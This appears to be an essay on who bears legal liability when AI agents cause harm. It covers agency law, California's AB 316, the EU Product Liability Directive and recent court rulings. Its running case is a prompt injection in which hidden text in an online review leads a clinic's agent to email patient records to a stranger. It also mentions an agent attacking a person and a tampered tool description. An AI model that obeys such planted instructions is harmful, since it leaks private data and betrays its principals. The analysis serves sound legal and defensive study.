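Agency law has long governed people who act on behalf of others. Under it, a principal and an agent both agree that the agent will act for the principal and under the principal's control. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) explains how these rules work for people and why they fit software badly.

An agent's actual authority covers what the principal asked for and what the agent reasonably believes the request implies. In Desai and Riedl's example, an employer tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office about 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant chooses a courier that charges $150, although others charge $100 and $75. The assistant probably had the authority to choose the most expensive one, because the employer set no budget and stressed the urgency.

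Unlike the claim, this test accounts for the gap between a goal and the steps towards it. A reasonable assistant asked to find a supplier's opening hours would open the supplier's website, but would not conclude from a review that the clinic wanted its patient list sent to a stranger. The receptionist's request therefore authorises the visit to the website but not the email, even though it helped to cause both.

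Apparent authority protects outsiders who deal with an agent when the principal's own conduct gives them reason to believe that the agent has authority. Suppose the hidden instruction had made the clinic's agent order 40 dental chairs from an unrelated company. If the clinic had introduced the agent to that company as its buyer, the company could reasonably rely on the order, and the clinic might have to pay. If the stranger had been selling the chairs, the stranger could not enforce the order, because the stranger would have known that the clinic had never agreed to it.

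Employers are also liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, a doctrine known as *respondeat superior*. To decide what falls within that scope, courts consider factors such as whether the employee was pursuing personal purposes. Cheong and colleagues argue that this test gives little guidance for software, which rarely has purposes of its own. They find it more natural to treat everything an AI agent does as within scope and hold the provider fully responsible.

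Prompt injection complicates their argument, because an agent that follows a stranger's instruction is arguably serving the stranger. But a clerk who pays a false invoice because the forgery is convincing is still trying to do the job, unlike one who takes a bribe to pay it and so abandons the employer's interests. The clinic's agent seems closer to the deceived clerk, which would support Cheong and colleagues' conclusion that its mistakes fall within scope.

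All of this applies to AI agents only by analogy, because software can't consent to a relationship and the threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter it. According to Desai and Riedl, Noam Kolt similarly argues in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual ways of disciplining human agents have no simple equivalents for AI. Kolt therefore turns to broader principles of inclusivity, visibility and liability. Desai and Riedl find these too vague to guide engineers, and criticise Kolt for concentrating on harm to principals and saying little about third parties.

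They would instead use agency law as a list of problems for software to prevent. They rely heavily on APIs, the interfaces through which programs interact, because a shop can use its API to control what an agent does. They think an agent can't buy even two pints of blueberries unless the seller cooperates. This seems too optimistic, because an agent that works through an ordinary browser needs no special interface. Amazon has gone to court to keep one such agent out of its customers' accounts.

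Agency law also assumes that people can tell who the principal is. Cheong and colleagues point out that the trainer, the host, the developer and the user all steer the same AI agent, so it can't give any of them undivided loyalty. The person who types the request may not be the principal. In one of their examples, a customer tells an airline's AI agent to book a flight from San Francisco to Seattle for under $300. The customer is at best a third party dealing with the airline. Although the customer wrote the request, the airline should probably be answerable for the agent's mistakes.

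### The defence that California removed

In civil cases, California bars the party that ran an AI agent from using the defence that the agent acted on its own. The governor signed the measure, AB 316, in October 2025, and LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records that the Assembly passed the final version by 78 votes to none.

Under the *California Code, Civil Code*, as published by FindLaw, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of other people or companies.

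None of this depends on who wrote the prompt. If Shambaugh sued MJ Rathbun's operator in California, the operator couldn't escape liability by saying that the agent had decided to attack him, even if that were true. The clinic, by contrast, could still argue that a stranger caused the leak, which is almost the opposite of saying that the agent acted autonomously. Evidence of who wrote the hidden text would then matter in dividing the fault.

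How a jury divides the fault could affect how much the patients receive. Under California's Proposition 51, from 1986, a defendant who shares the fault can owe all of a victim's financial losses but only its own share of the compensation for distress. If a jury assigned 80% of the fault to a stranger nobody could find and 20% to the clinic, the clinic might owe all of the patients' financial losses but only 20% of the compensation for their distress.

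AB 316 also doesn't automatically make anyone liable. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explained in its analysis of the bill that existing law already holds people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. The patients would still have to prove that the clinic had been careless. Mondaq's legal commentary *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* therefore describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted".

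Courts will have to distinguish the barred defence, that the agent acted by itself, from permitted evidence about foreseeability. The two can sound much alike when a defendant argues that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. For prompt injection, that argument gets weaker as warnings accumulate, since OpenClaw, in its own documentation, tells operators that web pages and emails can carry hostile instructions. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may see even unexpected behaviour by an AI as foreseeable, and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

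Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has also refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, expects responsibility to follow the people who designed the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence. Of these people, the claim would cover only those who designed the instructions.

### Defective products in the EU

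The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for the harm that defects cause, even if they took every reasonable care. An injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But if a company fails to disclose evidence a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes the product was defective. This should make providers less likely to respond to the threat of liability by discarding their logs, a problem that Cheong and colleagues foresee.

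Under the directive, an attacker's involvement doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, as long as a defect also contributed to the harm. The preamble gives the example of an outsider who exploits a security vulnerability. Who wrote the prompt would therefore matter less than whether the agent was as safe as people are entitled to expect. That could be hard to decide, because no current model resists every injection and one successful attack might not prove a defect. But a harness that labelled strangers' messages as the user's might well be defective.

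The directive wouldn't help the clinic's patients, because it covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but not invasions of privacy as such. Someone whose agent deleted their family photographs would have a better claim. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that people supply outside a commercial activity, which could rule out claims against the makers of some harnesses. Ordinary operators fall outside it too, although anyone who substantially modifies a product can count as its manufacturer. It is unclear whether rewriting an agent's persona file counts as a substantial modification.

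Patients in the EU would rely on data protection law for the leak. The clinic has to protect their records with appropriate security and, in a dispute, prove that its measures were appropriate. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an attack by outsiders does not by itself free an organisation from paying compensation. The clinic would need to justify letting an agent with access to patient records read strangers' reviews and send email. Showing that the receptionist had asked only about opening hours would do little to help.

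### A chatbot, a search summary and a shopping agent

Courts have so far ruled more often on what AI systems tell people than on what agents do. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a civil tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. According to Desai and Riedl, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives. It also suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the defence and ordered the airline to pay.

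The tribunal looked at whose website the chatbot was on. Moffatt had typed the question himself, so he would have had to bear the loss if responsibility went to the author of the prompt in the narrow sense. The tribunal didn't need to know how the chatbot worked, and the software may not have been a language model.

A German court reached a similar result in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Most of the context for these summaries comes from outside Google, through the user's search and other people's web pages. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that the court nevertheless called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities" and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. Both rulings concern false statements, and a court might reason differently about an agent that moves money.

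Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon didn't want the assistant in its customers' accounts. In March 2026, it won an order against Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US federal law against entering computers without authorisation. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the order that August in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the law applies to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

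The decision depended on how the assistant works, as described in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). The assistant takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site but never contact Amazon's computers directly. The judges concluded that the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that the user was therefore the one who entered Amazon's site.

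Of these rulings, this one comes closest to the claim, because the judges focused on the person directing the software rather than the software itself. But the user had typed only a shopping request, while Perplexity's servers had supplied the instructions for individual steps. The court could disregard the source of those instructions because the statute concerns who enters a computer, and a company doesn't enter Amazon's computers merely by sending instructions to the user's machine.

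The Ninth Circuit was reviewing only a preliminary order. It found that Amazon was unlikely to win its computer-access claims and that the other factors a court weighs also favoured Perplexity, and it sent the case back to the lower court. The judges said they were not deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability "in other contexts, including tort claims", as McCarthy (2026) quotes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its decision in place in September.

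The judges were concerned that Amazon's theory might expose ordinary users to criminal liability. But Eric Goldman, a law professor whose comments appear with McCarthy's post, points out that a ruling that users do the accessing also makes them the obvious people to sue. He notes that Amazon can still restrict its users through its terms of service. He also suggests that an agent's maker could become the legally relevant actor if it helped its users enough, though nobody yet knows how much help would be enough.

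The court didn't have to consider hidden text. If hidden text in a malicious product listing sent the assistant into a part of Amazon's site that the user had no permission to enter, then under the court's reasoning the assistant would still be a tool and Perplexity would still not have entered the site. But the statute applies only to people who access a computer intentionally, and the user would not have intended that access. The best defendant might be the listing's author, if that person could be found.

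### How the industry divides the work

Courts assign responsibility after harm has occurred. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, tries to divide the work of preventing it. The paper calls agent security a shared responsibility and describes each group's part. The last column of the table applies this division to the clinic.

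| Group | Its part, according to the Forum | What it could have done for the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of models | Anticipate likely uses, help others build safeguards and keep improving defences against injection | Train the model to ignore instructions in reviews |
| Deployers, who offer agents to users | Isolate the agent, limit its access, check inputs and outputs, watch for odd behaviour and keep logs where appropriate | Separate web searches from patient records |
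| Makers of tools and harnesses | Supply components for others to use, with no listed duties | Remove hidden text, or mark the review as a stranger's |
| Third parties, such as shops and websites | May be able to detect how much authority an agent has | Check reviews for hidden text |
| Users | Choose the agent's tasks and permissions | Withhold access that a task doesn't need |

This division is much more useful than the claim because it follows what each group can control. Its weakest point is that it assigns nothing to the makers of tools and harnesses. Elsewhere in the document, the Forum calls the harness a natural control point for monitoring, logging and enforcement. The WhatsApp demonstration, for example, worked only because the harness accepted a changed tool description. The Forum mentions directories of vetted tools but credits them to developers.

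It is also unclear whether the clinic is a deployer or a user. It looks like a deployer, with a long list of technical tasks, if it configured the agent for its staff, but more like a user, who mainly chooses permissions, if it bought a finished product. A small business could easily believe it was a user while its supplier treated it as a deployer, and then nobody would separate the web searches from the patient records.

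The Forum's document isn't binding, and it mostly describes what each group "can" do. The Forum's members also had an interest in stressing that responsibility is shared. But the Forum acknowledges a problem with one common way of passing responsibility to users: people may click through requests for approval without reading them, which creates only an illusion of oversight. Cheong and colleagues add that providers could use such approvals to present a harmful outcome as the user's own decision.

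### When the operator is also a victim

If the clinic had to pay whenever its agent leaked data, it could fairly object that it was also a victim, because a stranger had tricked its software and stolen its records. Strict liability, which applies even to people who took reasonable care, would seem to punish the clinic for somebody else's attack.

Ordinary negligence law avoids this by asking whether the clinic was careless. The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known version of the test. On that approach, an operator is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

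B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

B is the yearly cost of the precaution, P₀ and P₁ are the yearly chances of a leak without it and with it, and L is the loss from a leak. Suppose, with invented figures, that a leak would cost the patients €300,000 and has a 1% chance of happening each year. For €1,000 a year, the clinic could restrict the agent's email to approved addresses and cut the chance to 0.1%. The restriction would prevent €2,700 of expected harm a year, so the clinic would be careless not to adopt it.

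After the clinic has done so, an expected loss of €300 a year remains, which the patients bear under negligence law and the clinic bears under strict liability. Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties. Reasonable care currently can't eliminate the risk from prompt injection, since even the best defences only make successful attacks rarer or limit the damage.

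Somebody innocent has to bear the remaining loss, and there is a good case that it should be the clinic rather than the patients. Making the clinic pay compensates the patients without implying that the clinic did anything shameful. The clinic benefits from the agent, and the patients had no say in whether to use one. Strict liability also gives the clinic a reason to consider whether the agent is worth running at all, a question negligence law mostly leaves out.

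The clinic also chose what the agent could read and do. The Frontier Model Forum describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker generally needs all three to steal data through an agent. The clinic's agent only needed to read an untrusted website to find a supplier's opening hours. The clinic could have used one agent for web searches and another for patient records, so that the agent that read the hidden instruction had no access to the list.

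This reply is weaker when the operator had no real choice, as with the Copilot flaw, which only Microsoft could fix. Holding Microsoft's customers strictly liable would have compensated any victims but would not have made the product safer, unless the customers could recover the money from Microsoft.

The case for strict operator liability therefore depends partly on the contracts between operators and their suppliers. If the clinic could pass the cost of a faulty harness back to its maker, the maker would have a reason to fix it. But Cheong and colleagues observe that providers often use their terms of service to cap what they owe and to keep disputes out of court. A dental clinic is unlikely to negotiate better terms, so it could pay for a fault in software it cannot inspect or repair.
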